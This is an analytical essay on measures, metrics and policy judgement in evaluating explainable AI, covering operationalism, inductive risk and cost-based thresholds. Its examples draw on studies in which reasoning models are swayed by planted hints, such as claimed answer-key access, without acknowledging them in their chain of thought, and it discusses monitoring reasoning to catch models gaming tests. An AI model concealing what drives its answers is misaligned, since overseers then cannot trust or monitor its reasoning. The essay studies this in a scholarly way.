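# Measures, metrics and policy judgement in the evaluation of explainable AI

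## The claim, and the steps from a concept to a threshold

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to make an AI system's workings or outputs understandable to people. It is needed mostly for machine learning, where a program forms its own rules from data and even its makers cannot easily tell why it gave a particular answer. An explanation may be an image with the decisive regions highlighted, a list of weighted features, a decision tree or a few sentences of text. To find out whether an explanation works, researchers may count how many of the system's outputs a user can predict, or compare how well people do a task with and without the explanation.

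*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman, 2018) argues that "Metrics come from policy", where a metric is a threshold that someone sets on a measure in order to evaluate or decide. Suppose that users who have read a system's explanations predict 80 percent of its outputs correctly. That figure may be accurate and repeatable but still be of little help to a hospital deciding whether 80 percent is good enough to buy the system. The paper argues that the answer comes from outside the measurement.

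### What researchers measure

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to a research programme of DARPA, the US defence department's agency for advanced research. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, described an end user who depends on a system's recommendations and wants to know why it did something, when it fails and when to trust it. He listed five things to measure, which were user satisfaction, the user's mental model (how the user thinks the system works), task performance, trust and, for extra credit, correctability (finding and correcting the system's errors). He set no pass mark for any of them. An evaluator would define the metrics with the developers during the first phase, and would also test existing machine-learning techniques to get a baseline.

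Hoffman's group worked within that programme and drew up a simple chain to show its developers what needed measuring: the system generates an explanation, the user receives and understands it, and performance improves. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues later called this a "spoon feeding" model in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), because it leaves out the active work people do to make sense of a machine. The measures attached to the chain have lasted better than the chain. Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman revised their 2018 paper as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), which covers six kinds of measure.

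| Kind of measure | What the researcher wants to know | One way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Is the explanation clear, detailed and complete, taken by itself? | Researchers who did not build the system fill in a yes/no checklist |
| Explanation satisfaction | Do users feel that they sufficiently understand the system? | Users rate statements on a five-point scale |
| Mental model | How does the user think the system works, and where does it fail? | Users predict outputs, draw diagrams or think aloud |
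| Curiosity | Why did the user want an explanation? | Users tick reasons on a checklist |
| Trust and reliance | Does the user trust the system when trust is justified, and mistrust it when it is not? | Users rate their trust, ideally several times |
| Performance | How well do person and AI do the task together? | Researchers count successes in a fixed time, or errors |

The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) still gives goodness, satisfaction, mental models and performance as the major classes.

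Some of these measures are quite mechanical once a researcher has set them up. To score a mental model, a researcher can break an expert's explanation into parts and count how many appear in the user's own account. Hoffman and his co-authors do this with a car's cruise control, where the expert's explanation contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. A user who gives three of the six propositions scores 50 percent for completeness. Whether that counts as a rich or a poor mental model probably depends on whether the person wants to drive the car or repair it.

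Performance raises a similar difficulty because it can have several dimensions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of a drone that can explain itself. It may be slower than an ordinary drone, because it has to interact with a user, but more likely to succeed. Researchers can measure speed and success separately, but somebody still has to decide how much delay a better chance of success is worth.

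One of the recommended performance measures itself requires a threshold. In a trials-to-criterion study, researchers count how many cases a user has to work through before performing satisfactorily. The count is a measure, but to take it, researchers must first set a threshold for satisfactory performance, which Hoffman and his co-authors call a metric.

### The passage on metrics

The claim about policy takes up only a few lines near the end of the 2018 paper, where Hoffman and colleagues observe that people use the word "metric" both for a measure and for a threshold on a measurement scale. The first, looser use is common. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, for instance, counts understandability, transparency and trust among the "metrics" of earlier studies, but all three are measures in the stricter vocabulary. The 2018 paper also uses the looser sense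 in its title, although Hoffman and colleagues state that they have discussed measurement and not metrics. The 2023 title uses "Measures" instead.

They illustrate the difference with surgery, where success rate is the common scale but the threshold depends on the application. A surgeon who specialises in carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the wrist, might well be in trouble with a success rate below 90 percent, while a spinal surgeon with a 90 percent success rate would be considered exceptional.

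This shows that the scale does not fix the threshold, but it is less clear that it shows anything about policy. A spinal surgeon who succeeds nine times in ten is a miracle worker compared with other spinal surgeons, and anyone with the records could look up how often those others succeed. A surgeon is "in trouble" only if a hospital or licensing board has decided that a rate below some level calls for action. The example therefore includes both a comparison and a decision without separating them.

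After discussing surgery, they write that XAI researchers need to determine when performance is superior, acceptable or poor, and when a mental model is rich or impoverished, but that the answers do not emerge "directly or easily" from the theoretical concepts or the measures. An operational definition, a repeatable procedure for counting or measuring something, "tells you how to make measurements, not how to interpret them".

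*Measures for explainable AI* also asks when an explanation is sufficient, and adds the case of a system that recognises objects in photographs. Ideally the system would never miss, but a hit rate of 100 percent seems unlikely, so the question is whether the point of diminishing returns is at, say, 90 percent or 95. Even if a person and an AI together reach 95 percent, the remaining errors may be rare ones with unusually large consequences. The paper treats this as a matter of practical significance. It is a good reason not to base a threshold on hit rate alone, because two systems can have the same hit rate while the misses of one do far more harm.

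The authors leave these questions open. They hope answers will emerge as more XAI projects go all the way through to performance evaluation. In 2018 they thought this "may" happen, and by 2023 they thought answers could come only this way. This is slightly at odds with the claim, because if metrics come from policy, more evaluations will not produce them. A charitable reading is that whoever sets a threshold needs to know what performance is attainable and the consequences of failure, and that finished evaluations provide this knowledge. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists practical thresholds among its open questions.

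### Six steps, with intelligence as the example

The argument is older than the XAI programme. Hoffman made it in a 2010 book chapter, "Theory → Concepts → Measures but Policies → Metrics", whose title outlines the argument. In her review of the book, *How Can Human Performance in Real-World Teams Be Measured?*, Harenčárová (2014) summarised the chapter as saying that measures are laden with theory and metrics are a matter of policy. She also reports Hoffman's complaint that people often measure what is easy to measure, which may not be what matters most.

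In *Metrics, Metrics, Metrics, Part 2*, Hoffman, Hancock and Bradshaw (2010) spell out the reasoning in six steps from a concept to a metric, with intelligence testing as the example. They were writing about software for complex work, and were plainly tired of funding announcements that asked for metrics as if a number would bring understanding. The right-hand column below applies the same steps, with invented numbers, to a prediction task in which users forecast what an AI system will do.

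| Step | Intelligence test | Prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual measurable: a concept from a theory, with instances that one can identify and count | Intelligence | A user's mental model of an AI system |
| Operational definition: a repeatable procedure for counting or measuring | The test | Forecasting the system's output on 50 set cases |
| Numerical scale: the distinctions, in numbers or categories, that the procedure yields | IQ, a ratio of mental age to chronological age | Number of correct forecasts |
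| Measurement scale: a further scale that one calculates from the numbers | Percentile rank | Percentage correct |
| Measurement: a particular observation | One person's IQ and percentile | One user's 40 correct forecasts, or 80 percent |
| Metric: a value at which a decision changes | 85th percentile at age 16 for college; an IQ of 145 for "genius" | 90 percent correct before a user may work unsupervised |

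In the ratio form of the test, a ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old has a mental age of 12. Dividing that by the child's actual age and multiplying by the customary 100 gives an IQ of 120. The percentile rank then shows how that score compares with other people's. Everyone who follows the procedure up to this point should get the same result. The next step is to set a threshold, such as sending sixteen-year-olds to college only if they are at the 85th percentile or above.

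None of the five earlier steps involves college. A cutoff at the 85th percentile admits about 15 in every 100 people, regardless of the test's content or the group's overall ability, so setting it amounts to deciding how many places to offer and on what grounds. A country with more colleges could set the cutoff at the 60th percentile using the same test and scores, without its psychologists having made any measurement error.

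The threshold for genius is different because it attaches a word to a score without giving anyone a place anywhere. One might prefer to call that a convention. The example also makes the steps look less separate than they do in the table, because Hoffman, Hancock and Bradshaw already use "genius" at the step of the numerical scale, as an example of a distinction by category. A category cannot sort anyone until somebody sets its boundary, and setting the boundary is supposed to be the function of the metric.

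Judgement is also needed before the final step. The three authors write that the policy behind the choice of an operational definition, the answer to "What do we want to measure?", is "external to measurement". In the intelligence example, people had to want to know about intelligence and accept this test as a way of finding out. The metric adds a view of which scores are good enough for some purpose. The authors ask how anyone could determine where a threshold should be without a policy on what is desirable. A score of 85 percent correct might be a useful threshold in one setting and dangerous in another, and a 35 percent improvement might be significant or negligible. The three also propose "universal" levels for comparing new ways of working with old ones, though Hoffman later put his name to the statement that universal metrics do not exist.

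### What counts as policy

That later statement comes from a set of slides on military evaluation by Hoffman and Stoney Trent, an army officer at US Cyber Command. In *Measures and Metrics*, they illustrate "policy" with the height rule at a roller coaster. The concepts are safety, insurability and liability. The operational definition is the height of a child's head against a vertical ruler, the metric is a minimum height, and the policy is "Do not kill the customer or get sued." They note that the measure is the metric when the ruler is just a cut-out clown, as it often is, and a child as tall as the clown may ride.

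Policy alone does not set the height, though, because an engineer has to find out how small a passenger the restraint will hold. That finding and the policy aim of killing nobody together settle much of the choice of a number.

Trent and Hoffman's longer example is a tool that helps military teams map computer networks. They pair each measure with a metric: under eight hours to complete the assigned tasks, 90 percent of physical devices and paths on the map, and 60 percent positive feedback from users. They don't explain why they chose 60 percent over 50 or 75. For "CPU usage over time", the load the tool puts on a computer's processor, they list the metric as "TBD" (to be determined). They knew how to measure the load before anyone had decided how much of it to accept. They think the research sponsor is responsible for the policy.

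"Policy" therefore covers much more than government decisions. A sponsor such as DARPA makes policy when it decides what a programme is for. So does a hospital that sets the success rate at which it will review a surgeon, a regulator that requires a certain level of comprehension, or a legislature that writes a duty to explain into law. Each decides which goals to pursue, what drawbacks to accept and whose interests count.

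Using the word "policy" so broadly risks making the claim true by definition. If a lone researcher's choice of criterion in a trials-to-criterion study is also policy, it is hard to imagine a threshold that does not come from policy. The claim is worth testing only if something could count against it, such as a threshold that followed from a definition, a statistical result or a comparison, without anybody deciding what is acceptable.

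### Three claims in one

Hoffman and his co-authors run together three claims that need separate tests.

One is the logical point that an operational definition does not entail a threshold. For example, defining a user's score as the number of correct forecasts on 50 set cases does not determine how many are enough. A single definition that properly contained a threshold would be a counterexample. The clown and the trials-to-criterion study look like candidates, but in both, somebody chose the threshold and then built it into the procedure.

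A stronger claim is that nobody can interpret a score without a standard of what is good enough. The remark that a definition does not tell researchers how to interpret measurements comes close to this. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, as the authors' own work shows. Researchers can interpret an IQ score by its percentile rank, which places it among other scores, before they apply any metric. *Measures for explainable AI* also calls for psychometric testing, the statistical checking of tests and scales, to confirm that researchers interpret measures properly. Such testing would check assumptions like the one that a user who can predict an AI system must have a good mental model of it. Whether that assumption holds is a question of interpretation that evidence can answer. The claim is more plausible if "interpret" means "judge to be adequate or inadequate".

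The claim about origin is that the standard must come from policy. One can grant the point of logic and still deny this, because the standard might come from how people perform without an explanation, from a significance test, or from an ideal that belongs to the concept itself, such as an image recogniser that never misses. The authors are not consistent about how much they exclude. In 2010 they wrote that metrics do not arise "immediately or automatically" from measures, and in 2018 that they do not emerge "directly or easily", which leaves room for theory and measurement to contribute. Trent and Hoffman's slides, however, say that metrics do not come from the science, the theory or the measures at all. Their own roller coaster example is a difficulty for that version, since a park could have a clear policy on minimum height and still kill a customer if it set the height without checking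 what the restraint could hold.

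## Conceptual analysis: what an operational definition can and cannot settle

The safest of the three claims that Hoffman and his co-authors conflate seems to be the logical one, that an operational definition does not entail a threshold. People might expect it to partly because of operationalism, a doctrine from the 1920s that a concept has no content beyond the procedure for measuring it. If that were true, a researcher who defined "understanding" by a test would have fully specified what understanding is, and might reasonably hope that the definition also settled how much is enough.

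### Operationalism

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, studied matter under pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone else had produced. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to keep finding new ways to measure pressure as he went higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces his philosophy partly to this problem and partly to Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein had shown that physicists did not know what they meant by calling two distant events simultaneous until they specified how to check. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman drew the general lesson that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

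Bridgman's main example was length. A ruler can measure a table, but astronomers measure the distance to the moon by timing light's trip there and back. Bridgman held that two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly speaking should have different names. He accepted a single name as long as both procedures gave the same number wherever both applied.

Psychologists took up operational definitions more eagerly than anyone else. Edward Tolman, who experimented on rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. A researcher can use that definition to give every rat a number, such as 22 hours, but it doesn't settle when to feed them. That depends on whether the researcher wants the rats motivated or contented.

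The best-known slogan is older than Bridgman's book. In 1923 Edwin Boring, who seems to have later coined the word "operationism", wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this less dogmatically than it sounds. He called the definition narrow, offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and wished they had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". He also mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low on the tests but whose value to the army nobody doubted.

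The same article illustrates how a test can produce a score without settling whether that score is too low. Psychologists had supposed that the average "mental age" of Americans was sixteen, but Army testing during the First World War put it at about fourteen, and people were exclaiming that the country was a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that there might be cause for alarm if there were reason to believe that "we ought to be sixteen", or that other nations averaged sixteen. He had just defined intelligence by the test, yet he looked outside the test for a reason to call fourteen too low. His second reason is a comparison rather than a standard, and it would probably alarm only someone who already thought that Americans should keep up with other nations.

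Under strict operationalism, the procedure exhausts the meaning of the concept, so it is automatically valid and there is no point in asking whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Donald Gillies. If understanding were defined as forecasting an AI system's output on 50 set cases, users who had memorised the answers would understand the system by definition. Psychologists in the 1950s avoided this problem by asking about construct validity, which is roughly whether a test fits with everything else people mean by the concept. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his statement was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

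The logical claim that a metric contains no threshold is easiest to defend if a concept means only the procedure used to measure it. Few philosophers or psychologists still believe that. If a concept means more than its procedure, the extra meaning could include a standard of what is good enough.

### The argument, premise by premise

Hoffman and his co-authors assert the logical point without arguing for it at length. Spelled out, the argument might run as follows:

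1. An operational definition determines which number a case gets.
2. To call a number acceptable is to say what people ought to do about it, such as buy the system or let a user work unsupervised.
3. Which number a case gets does not entail what people ought to do about it.
4. So an operational definition does not determine which numbers are acceptable.

Research on language models provides a test of premise 1. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The steps look like an explanation, so researchers check their fidelity (in this literature, "faithfulness") by planting a hint in the question and looking for it in the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, defined faithfulness as whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint as a factor in the answer. He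 took 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models had switched to the hinted answer, and classified each case in three ways. The last column of the table below applies an invented threshold of 90 percent to his results for each model.

| Procedure | Cases classed as faithful | Models reaching 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Search the text for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% | 4 of 12 |
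| Run the same search, then let three language models vote on the cases it missed | 82.6% | 6 of 12 |
| Ask another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% | None |

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The text search counts this as faithful because it mentions the professor. The Sonnet judge counts it as unfaithful because the answer seems to come from the analysis and the professor's suggestion seems incidental. Young considers both readings defensible.

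It seems that the sentence about acknowledging a hint was too loose to be an operational definition, and that Young had three such definitions, each of which determined a number. By Bridgman's rule, the three should not share a name, because they disagree on the same cases. The three different numbers therefore don't refute premise 1, but the premise holds only for definitions that specify the search patterns and the wording of the judge's instructions. "At least 90 percent faithful" is not yet a usable metric, because it could admit half the models or none.

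Premise 2 needs a qualification, because people sometimes use "acceptable" just to report that a score satisfies a rule. During the Second World War, the US Army required candidates for officer school to score at least 110 on its General Classification Test. A clerk who called a score of 112 acceptable was stating a fact, even if the clerk thought the rule absurd. The Army made the "ought" judgement when it set the rule. According to Coumbe, Condly and Skimmyhorn, in *Still Soldiers and Scholars?*, a history of officer testing, the Army chose 110 "not for any objective reason" but because that score let it meet its wartime need for officers. Somebody could presumably have counted the vacancies, but that need had little to do with the score at which a man becomes fit to lead a platoon. In a smaller war, the Army might have set a higher minimum on the same test.

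Premise 3 is an instance of the point, usually traced to David Hume, that "ought" does not follow from "is" alone. Defining the verdict in terms of a score does not avoid the problem. If a researcher defines an adequate mental model as one that yields at least 45 correct forecasts out of 50, a score of 46 entails that the user's mental model is adequate, but "adequate" now means only "45 or more". A hospital can agree that a nurse's mental model is adequate in this sense and still wonder whether to let her rely on the system.

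The "universal metrics" that Hoffman and colleagues proposed in 2010 compare the best and worst performers under a new way of working with the best and worst under the old one, and label the possible outcomes from "minimal" to "superior". The result is "improved" if the worst performer does better than the old worst, and "good", one level higher, if the best performer does better than the old best. These labels follow from the scores, but their order reflects a preference for gains at the top over gains at the bottom. A hospital concerned mainly with its weakest X-ray reader would reverse that order. The definitions also overlap as worded. If the best performers get better and the worst get worse, the result is both "mixed" and "good", and the evaluator has to decide which to report.

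With these repairs the argument seems sound, but it shows only that an operational definition cannot supply a threshold by itself. It allows a threshold to follow from a definition combined with a goal and some facts about consequences, which is how decision theory derives thresholds from how bad each kind of error would be. It also allows for concepts that have a standard built into them.

### Measures that name an ideal

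Several measures in XAI research have evaluative words in their names. *Measures for explainable AI* asks whether a user's trust and reliance are "appropriate", and researchers speak of "correct" mental models and "faithful" explanations. Understanding these terms requires knowing which end of the scale is better. Someone who reports that a doctor relied on an AI system appropriately in nine cases out of ten is also reporting that something went wrong in the tenth. To this extent, the standard is part of the concept, and no sponsor or regulator had to supply it.

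An ideal is different from a minimum acceptable standard, though. The obvious ideal for fidelity is an explanation that matches what the model does in every respect, but a buyer who insisted on this would probably have to reject every system on the market. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers treated faithfulness as all or nothing, which set a potentially unrealistic bar. They recommended a graded notion as more useful in practice. This is sensible, but users must still decide which grade is good enough.

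It is unclear what level of trust would be ideal. *Measures for explainable AI* criticises the popular metaphor of calibration for assuming that trust moves towards a single stable value. A user can justifiably trust a system for one task and mistrust it for another, and Hoffman and his co-authors think this is normal in complex work. An evaluator who wanted one score for appropriate trust would have to decide how much weight to give each task.

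Published rates for reasoning models show the distance between ideal and threshold. The 10,276 cases come from an experiment reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). In February and March 2026, Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. By the Sonnet judge's classification, the share of influenced cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

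Young advises safety teams to choose models with "demonstrated faithfulness" for safety-critical uses, but he does not say what rate is sufficient. He names DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the latter at 84.9 percent, as having the most reliable reasoning traces. A ranking is enough for choosing among the twelve models, but someone deciding whether to use any of them needs to know if it matters that even the best model failed to acknowledge the hint in about one in ten of the cases where the hint influenced its answer.

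Whether a model acknowledges hints often enough depends a good deal on the use. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints about an automated grader in 96.4 percent of the cases where they changed its answer, but hints about the professor's opinion in only 24.2 percent. Those rates might satisfy an engineer who reads chains of thought to catch a model gaming its tests, but they should not satisfy a teacher who worries that the model will defer to any authority a student mentions.

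How close a model comes to the ideal also depends on which part of its output the reader sees. A keyword search, cruder than the Sonnet judge, found acknowledgements in 93 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. A company that monitors the reasoning could therefore find most of the influence, while a customer who sees only the answer would find none.

Finally, the rate counts only cases in which a hint changed the answer, and hints sway some models much more easily than others. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate of acknowledgement, but hints changed its answer in only 612 of the cases that Young classified, about 369 of them without acknowledgement. Given the same questions and hints, Qwen3.5-27B had a rate of 68.3 percent across 1,308 cases, which leaves about 415 unacknowledged. A buyer who set a minimum of 60 percent would accept Qwen3.5-27B and reject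 Seed-1.6-Flash, and would get slightly more cases of unacknowledged influence, which the minimum was presumably meant to prevent.

Some researchers have tried to say how much faithfulness each use requires. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, imagine a label stating that an explanation method is "85% faithful" to the underlying model. For them, the ideal level of faithfulness depends on the audience. It is high for developers who are debugging and for regulators who assign responsibility, medium for users, and low for people affected by a decision, whose explanations should build confidence.

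They offer no derivation for these levels, and the low one is open to dispute. In the same paper, they warn about people trusting untrustworthy systems. A patient who gains confidence from an explanation that barely matches the model seems to be an example. Whether low fidelity is acceptable here depends on what a hospital owes its patients, which the meaning of "faithful" does not settle.

A score of 100 percent may also be the wrong target. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If this is right, a perfectly faithful model could score below 100 percent on a measure that counts acknowledgements, and raising the score to 100 might not make the model any more faithful.

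Leading AI companies have not agreed on a measure of faithfulness or a threshold for it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that none of them reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both report some but differ in how they evaluate and present them. It points to comparing a model's scores before and after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes its behaviour. This would show whether post-training had reduced faithfulness, even without agreement on what rate is sufficient. A company would still have to decide how large a drop should delay a release.

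### Values in the choice of measure

The objections so far have been attempts to derive a standard from the measure itself. Another objection is that measures involve values, as standards do, so it is misleading to draw a line between science and policy.

The American journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) made a good case for this shortly before Boring's article appeared. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, he described how testers put together the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. They invented puzzles, tried them on children of different ages, and assigned a puzzle to the twelve-year-olds if, say, 60 percent of them could do it and only 20 percent of the eleven-year-olds could. For one item, twelve-year-olds had to define three of the words pity, revenge, charity, envy and justice. The testers accepted "It's what you get when you go to court" as a definition of justice but rejected "to be honest".

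The test thus contained thresholds, including the three words out of five and the 60 percent of children, long before any college set a cutoff on the scores. It also contained a view of justice, so a child who had learned at home that justice is a matter of honesty would lose a mark and be rated slightly less intelligent.

Designers of XAI measures make comparable choices. If a researcher tests users only on forecasting a system's outputs, a system can score well even if the people it turns down for loans don't know how to contest the decision. The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models for faithfulness under the text search with its panel of voting models, but seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. In *Lie to Me*, Young writes that relative rankings "remain stable" across the two procedures, which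 is hard to reconcile with these figures from his other paper. The top and bottom of the ranking do stay roughly in place, apart from Qwen3.5-27B.

The choice of measurement procedure can even determine whether a model passes, just as the choice of threshold can. Suppose a regulator required a faithfulness rate of 75 percent but let companies choose how to measure it. The same DeepSeek-R1 model would fail with 74.8 percent according to the Sonnet judge and pass with 94.8 percent according to the other procedure. Companies would then largely decide whether their models passed, even though the regulator had set the threshold.

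Hoffman and colleagues themselves attribute the choice of operational definitions to policy, so the objection counts more against the slogan "Metrics come from policy" than against the argument behind it. But if policy shapes both measures and metrics, as this concession implies, the slogan no longer identifies what is special about metrics.

Applying a procedure still differs from judging whether its result is good enough, although this is not a difference between science and politics. Once somebody has chosen a procedure, people with opposed goals can apply it and get the same result. Lippmann could have thought the official key for marking a child's definition of justice was foolish, and still used it to reach the same score as its author. To agree on whether that score was good enough for a place at college, they would have needed some agreement about what college is for.

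Evidence also bears on the choice of measure more than the word "policy" suggests. People's values may determine which concept is worth measuring, but a measure can still fail to capture that concept. If surgeons with low scores operate well, for example, that is a reason to doubt that the test captures what the army needs in a surgeon. Researchers can test the construct validity of forecasts as a measure of understanding in the same way.

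### Understanding as a matter of fact

Perhaps the most natural objection is that a person either understands something or does not, and no policy can change this. Gilpin and colleagues mention that a system might diagnose cancer from the hospital's name on the image. A radiologist who believes that such a system is responding to the shape of a tumour does not understand it, whatever pass mark a hospital board has set. Feeling that she understands it does not help either. Gilpin and colleagues also cite a 1970s experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer as showing that people are satisfied with empty information if it has the form of an explanation.

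People say without qualification that a person understands something. On one plausible account, this is true when she is close enough to complete understanding to succeed at the tasks that the context calls for. A driver's knowledge of cruise control may therefore count as understanding it, although the same knowledge would not be enough for a mechanic. A critic may object that understanding comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much of it counts. But on this account the context determines how much is enough, and researchers can discover whether a person has that much.

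The objector is right about a good deal here. Some contexts need no further specification, because the task allows only success or failure, and no authority chose the standard for success or could lower it. For example, if a stalled system restarts only after a particular sequence of steps, an operator who cannot work out the sequence does not understand the system well enough to restart it.

The account also fits what Hoffman and his co-authors say elsewhere. *Measures for explainable AI* holds that what counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to achieve. It lists questions that may lead someone to want an explanation, such as "How do I use it?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?" A user may know perfectly well how to use a system but have no idea how to avoid its failures. Whether she understands the system then depends on which question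 her work requires her to answer, and one can often find out which by watching her work.

Most tasks in XAI research are less clear-cut than restarting a machine. Users forecast an AI system's outputs with some rate of success, and saying that the context calls for successful forecasting does not specify what rate is enough. One could add a rate to the description of the context, for example by requiring a radiologist to foresee 95 percent of the system's errors. A fact about her understanding would then settle whether she passes, but only because whoever described the context set the threshold.

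The needs of different contexts can also conflict. Gilpin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger may need to know that the crash was meant to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. Each could understand the crash well enough for their own purposes but not for the others'. If the manufacturer can afford to develop and test only one kind of explanation, somebody has to decide whose purposes come first. That is a policy judgement even in a fairly narrow sense, because it concerns whose interests count.

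Both sides are therefore partly right. The objector is right that researchers can't simply decree what counts as understanding, and that some tasks come with their own standard of success. Hoffman and his co-authors are right wherever success is a matter of degree or several groups need different things from the same explanation, which covers much of what XAI researchers study. A hospital can learn from observation what its radiologists use a system for and which misunderstandings lead them to miss a tumour. But to decide how many missed tumours to accept in exchange for faster diagnoses, it must judge how much each matters.

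## Decision theory: how costs fix a threshold

Once a hospital has judged how much a missed tumour matters compared with a needless check, it can calculate much of the rest. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has a rule for turning the costs of two kinds of mistake into a threshold. Somebody still has to judge those costs, which supports Hoffman and his co-authors on that point, but the rule leaves less to policy judgement than their slogan suggests.

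### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid weighing this risk. No evidence ever fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, most people would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

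Statistical tests also depend on a threshold that somebody chose. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Rudner quoted a textbook saying that the usual levels had "become established in practice without any rigid theoretical justification". An XAI researcher who reports that an explanation significantly improved users' predictions has applied such a threshold.

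Rudner's argument only partly helps Hoffman and his co-authors, because it puts the value judgement inside the scientist's own work. The division of labour they need comes from one of his critics. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. For example, tests on a sample might make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a physician inoculating a child. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the decision will be wrong for one of them, so it is better to give both the probability and let each decide.

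Similarly, a laboratory that tests explanations may produce results that interest both a hospital and an online shop. It can report that users caught 60 percent of an AI system's errors and let each buyer decide whether that is good enough. One result has to serve people with different things at stake, which is a good reason for the division between researchers who measure and bodies that set metrics.

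Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. His answer is consistent, but it leaves unclear what scientists are doing when they report a probability, and Jeffrey counted the objection among the weightiest against his view.

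In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that the problem arises earlier, when researchers classify their data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers fed rats three different doses of dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people unprotected. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent, and officials used it to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

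Douglas argues that estimating the uncertainty and passing it on does not remove the judgement, because someone must decide whether the estimate is reliable enough. She does not think scientists can hand the responsibility to overseers either, who would have to follow every choice in the laboratory and would often be unable to see where errors might arise. She allows values to affect how much evidence to demand, but not to replace evidence.

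XAI researchers also face doubtful cases. Before counting the errors that users catch, they must decide which of the system's outputs were errors, and radiologists may disagree about an X-ray. Jeffrey's division is therefore less clear-cut than it looks. It still seems workable in many cases, because researchers can publish results under both readings of the disputed outputs. If a hospital would make the same decision under either reading, the remaining judgement does no harm.

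Philosophers still disagree about who should do the weighing. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid doing it, for practical reasons. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* replies that a serious concern for society is a reason not to ask individual scientists to consider social consequences. Hoffman and his co-authors could accept either view, provided that someone does the weighing.

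The problem arises even when no one has an immediate decision to make. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which models' scores suggested that people's life outcomes are only weakly predictable. Governments may pass up more effective policies if researchers wrongly believe this, or waste money on algorithms if researchers wrongly believe the opposite. Anyone who treats the scores as evidence about predictability has to weigh those two mistakes.

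### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a user must accept or reject an AI system's output, which is wrong with probability *p*. Rejecting a correct output is a false alarm, or false positive, and costs C_FP. Accepting a wrong output is a miss, or false negative, and costs C_FN. Both are in addition to the cost of responding correctly.

A user who rejects the output makes a mistake only if it was correct, so the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of accepting is *p* × C_FN. Rejecting is better when *p* × C_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

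*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The same formula applies to any action that guards against a possible problem. It is a special case of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost.

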